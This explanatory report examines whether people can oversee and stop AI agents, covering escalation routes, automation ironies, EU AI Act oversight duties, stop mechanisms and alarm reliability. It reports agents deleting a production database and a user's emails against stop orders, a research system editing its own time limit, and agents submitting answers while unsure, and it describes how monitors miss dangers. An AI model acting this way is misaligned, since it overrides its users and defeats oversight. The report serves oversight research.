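# Whether human overseers can take back control when AI agents escalate

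## How AI agents hand decisions back to people, and what that assumes

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Companies that use agents usually keep a person available for decisions they do not want software to make alone. For example, an agent working overnight on a company's servers may stop and ask an engineer whether to delete a storage volume that it has classified as unused. The engineer is the overseer, the person the company expects to monitor the agent, answer its requests and intervene. An escalation passes a decision or a task from the agent to the overseer, and can be started by the agent, an automated check or a rule.

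Nothing has gone wrong so far, but the engineer was asleep, did not follow the previous four hours of work, and has only the agent's message to go on. If she approves and the volume holds last quarter's invoices, asking her will not have prevented the mistake.

Sometimes an agent acts without asking a person first. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that serves car-rental firms. A coding agent on a routine task ran into a credential mismatch in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and looked for an access token in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion destroyed the company's production database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore service.

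### Five routes to a person

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the various ways a decision can reach a person. The most familiar is the permission prompt, a request that the overseer approve or refuse one proposed action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which the agent asked before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic began to make an automated check the default instead on most of its plans, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would cover the engineer's storage volume.

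An agent can also ask a question unprompted. OpenAI (2025), in a since-replaced version of its guidelines for model behavior, told its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask where appropriate. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), sampled 500,000 completed Claude Code turns (a turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) and had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. In 35% of cases the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 21% it stopped to get diagnostic information or test results. Requests for approval before an action, the kind the engineer received, made up 11%. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

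The automated check is a third route, though most of its alarms never reach a person. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks any commands that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. The refusal goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

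Claude Code backs up the check with a fixed rule that counts blocks and requires no judgement about any particular action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the check and asks the human. If the agent is running in a mode with no screen for asking anyone, the software ends the process.

Finally, the person can interrupt the agent without being asked. In Anthropic's data, new users did so in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Somebody has to be watching to interrupt, so the sleeping engineer could not have done so.

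### The argument for escalation, premise by premise

Why would handing over a decision make an agent safer? Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, and so, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, let alone test them all. Some dangerous decisions will therefore come up only while the agent is running. If those decisions go to a competent person, the reasoning continues, that person will prevent the harm. The conclusion needs seven premises:

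1. The call comes when it should. The agent, check or rule has to recognise that this deletion is not routine, and raise it beforehand.
2. The overseer attends to it. A message that the engineer sleeps through, or approves by reflex with forty others, does not count.
3. Enough time remains. The interval between the call and the moment when a correct answer would come too late has to be longer than the engineer needs.
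4. The overseer comes to understand the situation: what the volume holds, which programs depend on it, why the agent thinks it unused.
5. The overseer is free to deal with it, and is not already handling another agent's emergency.
6. The overseer has the skill. She must be able to investigate a storage system herself, and not merely to read the agent's opinion of one.
7. The action available works. If she refuses, the refusal has to reach the agent and every process it has started.

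The argument fails if any one of its seven premises is false. For example, a rested, undistracted expert with full documentation cannot prevent a deletion if the message arrives after it. Even small failure rates add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds in 95 out of 100 escalations. All seven then hold in about 70 if the failures are independent, in 95 if they all fall in the same five escalations, and in 65 if no two coincide. A good result on one premise, such as a reliable alarm, therefore does not show that the whole arrangement works.

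An accident does not always follow when the argument fails. If the engineer never answers and the agent waits, the data stay where they are. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a system can wait for a person without further harm, and the third premise is much easier to satisfy where one exists. A safe state helps less if the servers will run out of disk space at four, and in any case stopping an agent is easier than taking over its work.

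The list also assumes the overseer's good will. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law defined human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the effectiveness of oversight depends on "epistemic access, causal power, self-control, and fitting intentions". The first two correspond roughly to premises 4 and 7. The other two also matter, because an engineer whose bonus depends on the agent finishing by morning has a reason to approve its request.

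### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Doubts about several of these premises are much older than language models. The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on chemical plants and similar industries with some examples from the flight deck. *Ironies of Automation* describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. But the designer also makes mistakes, which cause trouble in operation, and cannot automate everything. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that were too difficult to automate, not tasks chosen because people do them well. Most of the remaining work is watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

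Drawing on vigilance experiments that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but someone then has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators log readings does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that operators cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because plants install computers to decide faster than people and take more variables into account. Operators can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for judging the results.

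Taking over a process requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and makes the output swing around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who now only monitors may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. Yet a plant that needs a manual takeover is probably behaving abnormally, so its operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

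Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators, she observed, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that preparation time, and must either act on minimal information or spend time finding out more.

Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure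 are unacceptable. For the cases in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills through a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or through simulator practice if that was unrealistic. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a developing fault hides it until it is beyond control. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies. She found it ironic that plants trained operators to follow procedures and then relied on them to think for themselves when the procedures did not cover a situation. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

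Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, some of them preliminary, and reports no experiment of her own. Parts of the argument may not apply to AI agents. The half-hour limit on attention, for instance, applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, while a coding agent produces a lot of text. Bainbridge also wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the central irony now applies to AI agents, but describe their evidence as emerging.

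### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European lawmakers have turned some of the seven premises into legal duties. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, singles out a class of "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 obliges their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the system reach its deployer (the organisation that uses it) in a form that enables overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

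- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26, a companion provision, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden explained this duty at a seminar that Langer and colleagues reported. It does not apply to private end users.

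Of the premises, the law best covers understanding, skill and a working means of control. On attention, it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which will not keep them alert through a night shift. Article 14 sets no minimum response time and no limit on how many systems one person may supervise. It does set a minimum number of people for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Regulators could perhaps interpret the word "effectively" to cover time and workload, but technical standards were meant to supply the detail, and they are late.

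The delay is one reason Article 14 does not yet apply. High-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing the late standards and the slow arrival of national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that frees disk space for an ordinary company would probably fall outside both groups.

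### Why look at drivers, pilots and plant operators

People have supervised AI agents for only a few years, but researchers have studied drivers, pilots and plant operators working with automation for decades. In a simulator, researchers can make the automation fail at a chosen second and time the person's response. Mitchell and colleagues trace today's "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg reviewed older research on imperfect automation and argued that many supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are not so new.

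Software agents differ considerably from cars, though, in ways that make some handoffs easier and others harder. Much software can wait for a person to respond, while a car at speed cannot. Mistakes in software are also often reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible, though Claude classified the actions itself and looked at each one in isolation. Many handoffs also come soon after the person was last involved. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

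However, agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. They also increasingly delegate to subagents that work in parallel, so the work, as Anthropic acknowledges, is no longer neatly visible as a single thread. A pilot knows the assigned altitude and can check it on a gauge, but a request to tidy up some servers has no single correct outcome to check against. The overseer often learns what happened from the agent's own report, which, Mitchell and colleagues warn, can conceal failures. Pilots also train for their role, whereas the overseer of an agent is often just its user, who wanted help with a task and has to supervise the agent as a result.

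## Approving, stopping, steering and taking over

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control". ChatGPT would ask permission before consequential actions, and users could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop a task at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes this promise as an example of how companies make the user responsible for preventing harm. The promise also groups approving, interrupting, taking over and stopping together as "control", though they require very different amounts of knowledge.

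### Six kinds of control

Suppose the engineer who was asked about the storage volume also has an agent moving a shop's customer records from an old database to a new one, which programmers call a migration. She can control the agent in at least six ways.

| Act | What she must know | What she must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one action | What the command will change, and whether anyone can reverse it | Refuse, and have the refusal take effect |
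| Pause | That something may be wrong, and that the half-moved records can wait | Suspend the agent and everything it has started, without losing its progress |
| Stop for good | That the agent should not continue | End every process and cancel the agent's access to both databases |
| Undo | Which records the agent changed, and what has used them since | Restore the old records without losing new orders |
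| Redirect | What the shop wanted, what the agent has done, and where it went wrong | Give an instruction that the agent follows and retains |
| Finish by hand | All of this, and how to carry out the rest of the migration | Do the work herself, with the right access, in the time left |

Stopping an agent for good requires the least from an overseer. A colleague who knows nothing about databases could do it after hearing that the agent was misbehaving. But somebody has to notice the misbehaviour first, and Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

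The engineer can approve a command with one click, but she has to predict its effects to have good grounds for approving it. Refusing is easier, because not understanding the command is reason enough to refuse it, and a refusal usually only causes a delay.

To undo the agent's work, she needs a record of it that she can read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, before answering this trivia question. The log of a migration could easily be much longer.

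To redirect an agent, overseers have to find its mistake, which may not show in the result. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's checks. The researchers had no reason to redirect the agent until they went through the procedure and found the shortcut.

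A takeover, in which the overseer does the task or directs its next steps after the agent has given it up, belongs in the last two rows of the table. Passi and Singh found that agent builders concentrate on ways to intervene and do less to help users know and observe what an agent is doing. They note that a confirmation prompt is usually easier to build than a clear record of the agent's work. An overseer may therefore have all the controls she needs but know only enough to stop the agent.

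### A user who could not stop her agent

Even the simplest act can fail, as Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, found in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and had access to her email. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

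Her real inbox was much larger. An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and when that space fills up, the software condenses the earlier material into a shorter version. This step is called compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during it. Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on February 23, show what happened next:

- At 6:00 PM, Yue asked what was going on and what the agent was doing.
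- At 6:01, she told it not to do that.
- At 6:02, she told it to stop and not do anything.
- At 6:03, she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept issuing commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also relies on Yue's account. The screenshots give the times of her messages but not when the processes ended, so they show only that she needed more than three minutes to stop the agent.

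Yue was paying attention, saw within a minute that the agent was doing something wrong, and knew how to end it, but she lacked a means of control that worked from her phone. Her instruction to ask first and her later orders to stop were only messages in the same conversation. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware. If so, the software probably treated her longer orders as ordinary conversation, and few people in a hurry would remember the exact wording. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model following an instruction.

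Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had assumed that what worked on a small inbox would work on a large one. Developers can reduce this risk. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to do better. It is still safer to put a limit where the agent can't forget or change it. When Sakana AI tested an automated research system in 2024, some experiments ran past the researchers' time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

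Passi and Singh use "steering" to mean control that people exercise before the agent starts, such as restricting which directories it can open or how many times it can use a tool. These limits protect the engineer's data even while she is asleep, as long as software outside the agent enforces them.

### What a 35-second halt leaves undone

Some developers are building stop mechanisms that bypass the model. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the company's defences from training to public release, including isolated test environments and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name, used for research, that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

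*OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions. If a job has to stop, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses all such requests until the service is back.

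Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models. The company's public services have separate arrangements, so a business that uses an OpenAI agent may not have the same 35-second stop.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. In September 2026 a person at OpenAI acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). One remedy is to stop by default. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under this rule the process stops even if nobody answers the alert,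 though perhaps half an hour after the trouble began.

Stopping a model's output prevents the agent from choosing further actions, but it does not restore deleted files, recall messages or make a leaked password secret again. A script that the agent has already started may also keep running if it can run without the model. Fastly's *How AI Runtime Control works*, the documentation for a product that passes a company's requests to AI providers, describes a similar limitation in which deleting an access key blocks new requests but lets those already under way finish normally. After any such halt, the overseer still has to find out what the agent did, and someone has to finish or reverse the work.

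### When an agent can wait

Much of the research on handoffs concerns automated driving, and there is good reason to doubt that it applies to agents. A car on a motorway travels about 30 metres every second while its driver works out what is happening, but an agent can often just stop. OpenAI has built a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user, who inspects the work and lets it continue if the alarm was false. If the user can do this when convenient, it hardly matters whether drivers need five seconds or fifteen to take over.

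This objection is right for a lot of agent work, but it holds only if a pause leaves everything the agent's work affects, and not just the agent, in a safe state. The state is safe if nothing the agent started is still causing damage, other people and programs can cope with the way it left things, and the situation will not get worse while everyone waits. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a stop that ends in a safe state, and a button that only kills the agent's process cannot guarantee that.

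A safe state can stop being safe, for instance when a deadline passes. Reaching one also doesn't make earlier actions reversible. An agent that has emailed a confidential report to the wrong customer can sit idle for a month without making things worse, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

Pausing an agent is usually safe when it is drafting a document or changing a test copy of some software, but may not be when it is halfway through migrating data to a new database. If the agent has copied half of a shop's customer records and the shop still uses the old database for everything, the migration can safely wait. But if the shop's website already writes new orders to the new database while its invoicing program reads from the old one, every order that arrives during the pause will be missing from the invoices. An agent that pauses in the middle of an update may also leave records locked, so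 that other programs cannot use them. Developers can avoid some of these problems by grouping changes into transactions, which a database applies either completely or not at all, and letting the agent pause only between transactions.

Undoing the migration may not be possible either. BestHub, a website for software developers, reconstructs an outage from December 2024 that did not involve an AI agent. A company's new monitoring service had passed its checks on test servers the day before. Engineers applied it to all their server clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m., and the first alert came at 3:13. The service put such a heavy load on the system that managed the clusters that the engineers could not quickly use it to roll back the change. They first had to reduce the load and block new requests.

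Pausing an agent does not reverse a payment it has already sent. Somebody has to ask the bank or the recipient to return the money, and may be less likely to succeed the longer they wait. The overseer's best opportunity to control the payment was to refuse it beforehand. Pausing can also cause a second payment, because an agent that stopped after sending the money but before recording the payment may pay again when it resumes. The overseer should therefore check the bank account as well as the agent's records before letting it continue.

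An agent defending a computer network under attack is much more like a car at speed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that AI can help defenders detect and respond to intrusions, but can also help attackers steal passwords and exploit weaknesses faster. If the defending agent pauses, the attacker gains time. Disconnecting the affected machines may protect the data, but in a hospital it may also cut doctors off from patient records. Bainbridge's rule for plants, that the first response has to be automatic where a failure develops within seconds, applies here too. The defending system could, for example, isolate a single machine at once and leave a person to decide whether to disconnect the rest.

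Pausing one of several agents that depend on one another can cause errors in the others. For example, one agent might count a shop's stock while another accepts orders and a third books deliveries. If the engineer pauses only the agent that counts stock, the shop may go on selling goods that it no longer has. Passi and Singh note that multi-agent systems can fail when one agent passes incomplete information to another or does not request what it needs. A badly chosen pause can cause such failures. It would be better to stop accepting orders first, let the other two agents process the orders already received, and then pause them as well. To do this, the engineer needs to know which agents depend on which, and these dependencies can change if the agents start subagents.

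The driving research is therefore most relevant to tasks that cannot wait, such as network defence or a migration that is already handling live orders. In tasks that can wait, a quick response matters less, but the overseer still has to notice the request, understand the work and have the skill to handle it. The contrast with cars is only partial, because some automated cars can stop themselves if the driver does not respond within a transition time set by regulation. Developers also partly decide whether an agent can wait. For instance, a payment agent that holds each transfer for an hour gives the overseer an hour to refuse it.

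### Tasks that nobody can finish by hand

Finishing a task by hand requires somebody who can do it. If the engineer has lost the skill or never had it, a colleague may be able to help, but some tasks are more than any colleague could do. If a bank's agent checks a hundred thousand payments an hour for fraud, for example, the bank's staff could judge any one of them but could not keep up with them all. Other tasks may be too difficult for people at any speed, such as an analysis that uses a method nobody at the company understands.

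The overseer of such an agent can still stop it or restrict what it does. She then has to decide whether the work continues, within what limits, and what happens if it stops. The bank could plan for its staff to check only large payments if the agent is stopped, let small ones through and delay the rest. Customers would get a slower service with more fraud, but people could run it. If the bank has no such plan, or could not afford to carry it out, the overseer will be under great pressure to leave the agent running even when she suspects a fault.

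Approving and redirecting also become harder, since both depend on judging the agent's work. Bainbridge thought this impossible where a computer had replaced human judgement because that judgement was not good enough. But checking a result can be much easier than producing it. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, an agent had to determine for each moment of a video whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, Ryo, could check the result without repeating the work by looking at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately in a walking fly. If they did not, an earlier step had gone wrong.

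Ryo's graph would not reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs, and the graph still looks plausible. Asking the agent to explain its work may not help. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect.

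Developers could also agree to limit how far AI systems exceed human abilities. OpenAI has proposed such limits for future systems, which would rise as confidence in safety improves and people become more capable. It wants the first safety check to assess how well people can monitor a model. The AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. Passing it would not guarantee that a person could take over, because someone who can see that an agent is going wrong may still be unable to finish its work.

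## Whether the agent or an alarm calls the human at the right moment

Good controls only help an overseer who knows when to use them. The engineer responsible for the storage volume is asleep, so she depends on a trigger to wake her, such as the agent's own question, an automated alarm or a fixed rule. The trigger can miss a danger, so that the agent deletes last quarter's invoices while she sleeps, or it can raise a false alarm and wake her about a volume that really is unused.

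Developers can usually make a check miss fewer problems by making it more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. Losing a few minutes of sleep to a false alarm is far less harmful than losing a database, but an engineer who has got up for nothing many times may not get up when the alarm is real.

### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

Three numbers determine how often an alarm is real. Let p be the share of the agent's actions that are dangerous, H the hit rate (the share of dangerous actions that set off the alarm) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that set it off). Real alarms then come to pH of all actions and false alarms to (1 − p)F, so the share of alarms that are real is

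pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a check catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

Catching more of the dangerous actions hardly helps. If the check caught all ten, only 10 of 210 alarms, about 5%, would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would help much more, because 9 of about 19 alarms would then be real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold gives mostly false warnings if the danger is rare enough. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, however, describes a "fail-safe approach", common in safety-related work, in which designers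 set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible.

Tests of monitoring software can understate how many of its alarms will be false in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a monitor whose alarms are mostly real in the test may raise mostly false ones in use. Adjusting the alarm threshold can only help so much, because a monitor's scores take a limited number of values. If 2% of harmless sessions get the highest possible score, no threshold can bring the false-alarm rate below 2% without switching the alarm off. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector caught 82% of the calls in which an agent leaked information, but only 24% of its alarms were real.

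At a large developer, even a very low alarm rate produces more alarms than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about monitoring the agents they use internally. Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, but that makes about 100,000 a week. Software filters and summarises them, and people read about 50. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding runs for review.

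A second automated check can make the alarms that reach a person much more likely to be real. If it passes on 90% of the 9 real alarms in the example and 5% of the 200 false ones, the engineer receives about 18 alarms, of which 8 are real. However, roughly one more real danger is missed, and the check helps less if the same things mislead both checks. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, has an automated reviewer that, like Claude Code's, sends its refusals back to the agent first. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats with this reviewer interrupt the user, but this figure doesn't show whether the interruptions came in the right chats.

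Developers can also raise p by confining the alarm to actions where a mistake would be hard to repair. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, that would be 80 of the 10,000. Suppose 8 of the 10 dangerous actions are among those 80. A rule requiring approval for all 80 would then be right 10% of the time, without any detector. If the automated check examined only those 80 actions, it would raise about 7 real alarms and 1 or 2 false ones. It would also miss about 3 of the 10 dangerous actions, including both of the reversible ones.

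### What people do when alarms are usually false

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. When a quarter of the alarms were true, these students answered roughly a quarter of them, so they would miss about three in four real alarms unless they could tell which were real.

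*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) covers a wider range of alarms in four experiments with 256 participants. The participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they placed orders that required mental arithmetic and decided whether to rework containers of the finished product. A red light meant that a container was probably bad, and a green light that it was probably fine. The detector always flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. Only the proportion of bad containers varied, so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real. By the formula above, this means that between about 5% and about 82% of the containers were bad.

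Participants in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was real. By the second half of the session, they responded to almost every alarm when 70% or 90% were real, but to only about 16% when 10% were. Of the 35 people whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Participants lost as many points for missing a bad container as for a needless rework, so ignoring alarms that were mostly false earned more points and left more time for arithmetic. Getty and colleagues also found that people responded slowly to warnings that were seldom real, and judged this close to optimal for the rewards on offer.

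With about 22 false alarms for every real one, investigating every alarm is worthwhile if missing a real danger does more harm than 22 needless investigations. At five minutes each, those investigations would take less than two hours, and restoring a deleted database can easily take longer. But investigating all 209 alarms would take the engineer more than 17 hours, and if she has other work, she may neglect alarms that the company would want her to investigate.

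In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants could check whether an alarm was real, and they nearly stopped ignoring alarms. The check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. When participants were given a third task, those with only 10% real alarms ignored most of them again, although those with 30% real alarms still usually checked. An engineer with an alarm that is right 4% of the time is probably closer to the participants with a third task, because finding out whether a storage volume is in use takes much longer than eight seconds and may not give a definite answer.

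The strength of the link between false alarms and neglect varies across studies. Drivers in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored warnings whether they were reliable or not, and some earlier simulator studies found that false alarms made little difference to compliance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* even found a benefit in a system that gave four false alarms for every miss, because systems that missed dangers appeared to harm performance. However, that ratio is far lower than the example's 200 false alarms to one miss.

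### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent that recognised its own uncertainty could ask only when it needed to. Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, and in Anthropic's data its questions increased faster than its users' interruptions did. But usage records cannot show which questions it should have asked and did not. Measuring that requires knowing beforehand what information the agent lacks.

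Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, arranged this for 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators removed or obscured some of the necessary information, or made it contradictory, leaving three to five gaps in each task. One database task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied the missing fact only if the question addressed one of the gaps. The researchers measured recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a gap. They combined the two as

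2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks about everything scores low on this measure. If it asks fifty questions and resolves four gaps out of five, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%.

In tests reported in April 2026, agents solved far fewer tasks when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask. On the programming tasks, it fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5% on the database tasks, where it resolved only 14% of the gaps. More than half of its questions were relevant, so its main fault was that it seldom asked. Claude more often detected that something was wrong, but in 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an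 answer anyway.

Agents cannot ask everything before the engineer goes to bed, because many gaps appear only after the work starts. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions but not the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

The software around a model also affects whether it asks for help. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested complete coding products in May for *HiL-Dynamics* and found that they rarely used their own tools for asking questions, in some cases because the product discouraged questions once the agent had started writing code. Emphatic instructions to ask and an extra tool for asking raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%. The best instructions for Claude Code raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%. Companies therefore can't assume that every agent will respond in the same way to an instruction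 such as "ask if unsure".

Training can improve this judgement. In the HiL-Bench study, the researchers rewarded a smaller model for each relevant question and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. Newer models score much higher. On the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page in December 2026, the best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, compared with 4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38%, up from an average of 24% in April, so changes in the testing may account for part of the rise.

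Knowing when to ask is harder in real work than in HiL-Bench, where every task contains at least three gaps and an agent that asks a question has a good chance of finding one. Many ordinary tasks contain none, so an agent that asks as readily there will ask more needless questions, for the same reason that a detector raises more false alarms when danger is rare. The simulated colleague also answers at once, at any hour, which a real colleague can't always do.

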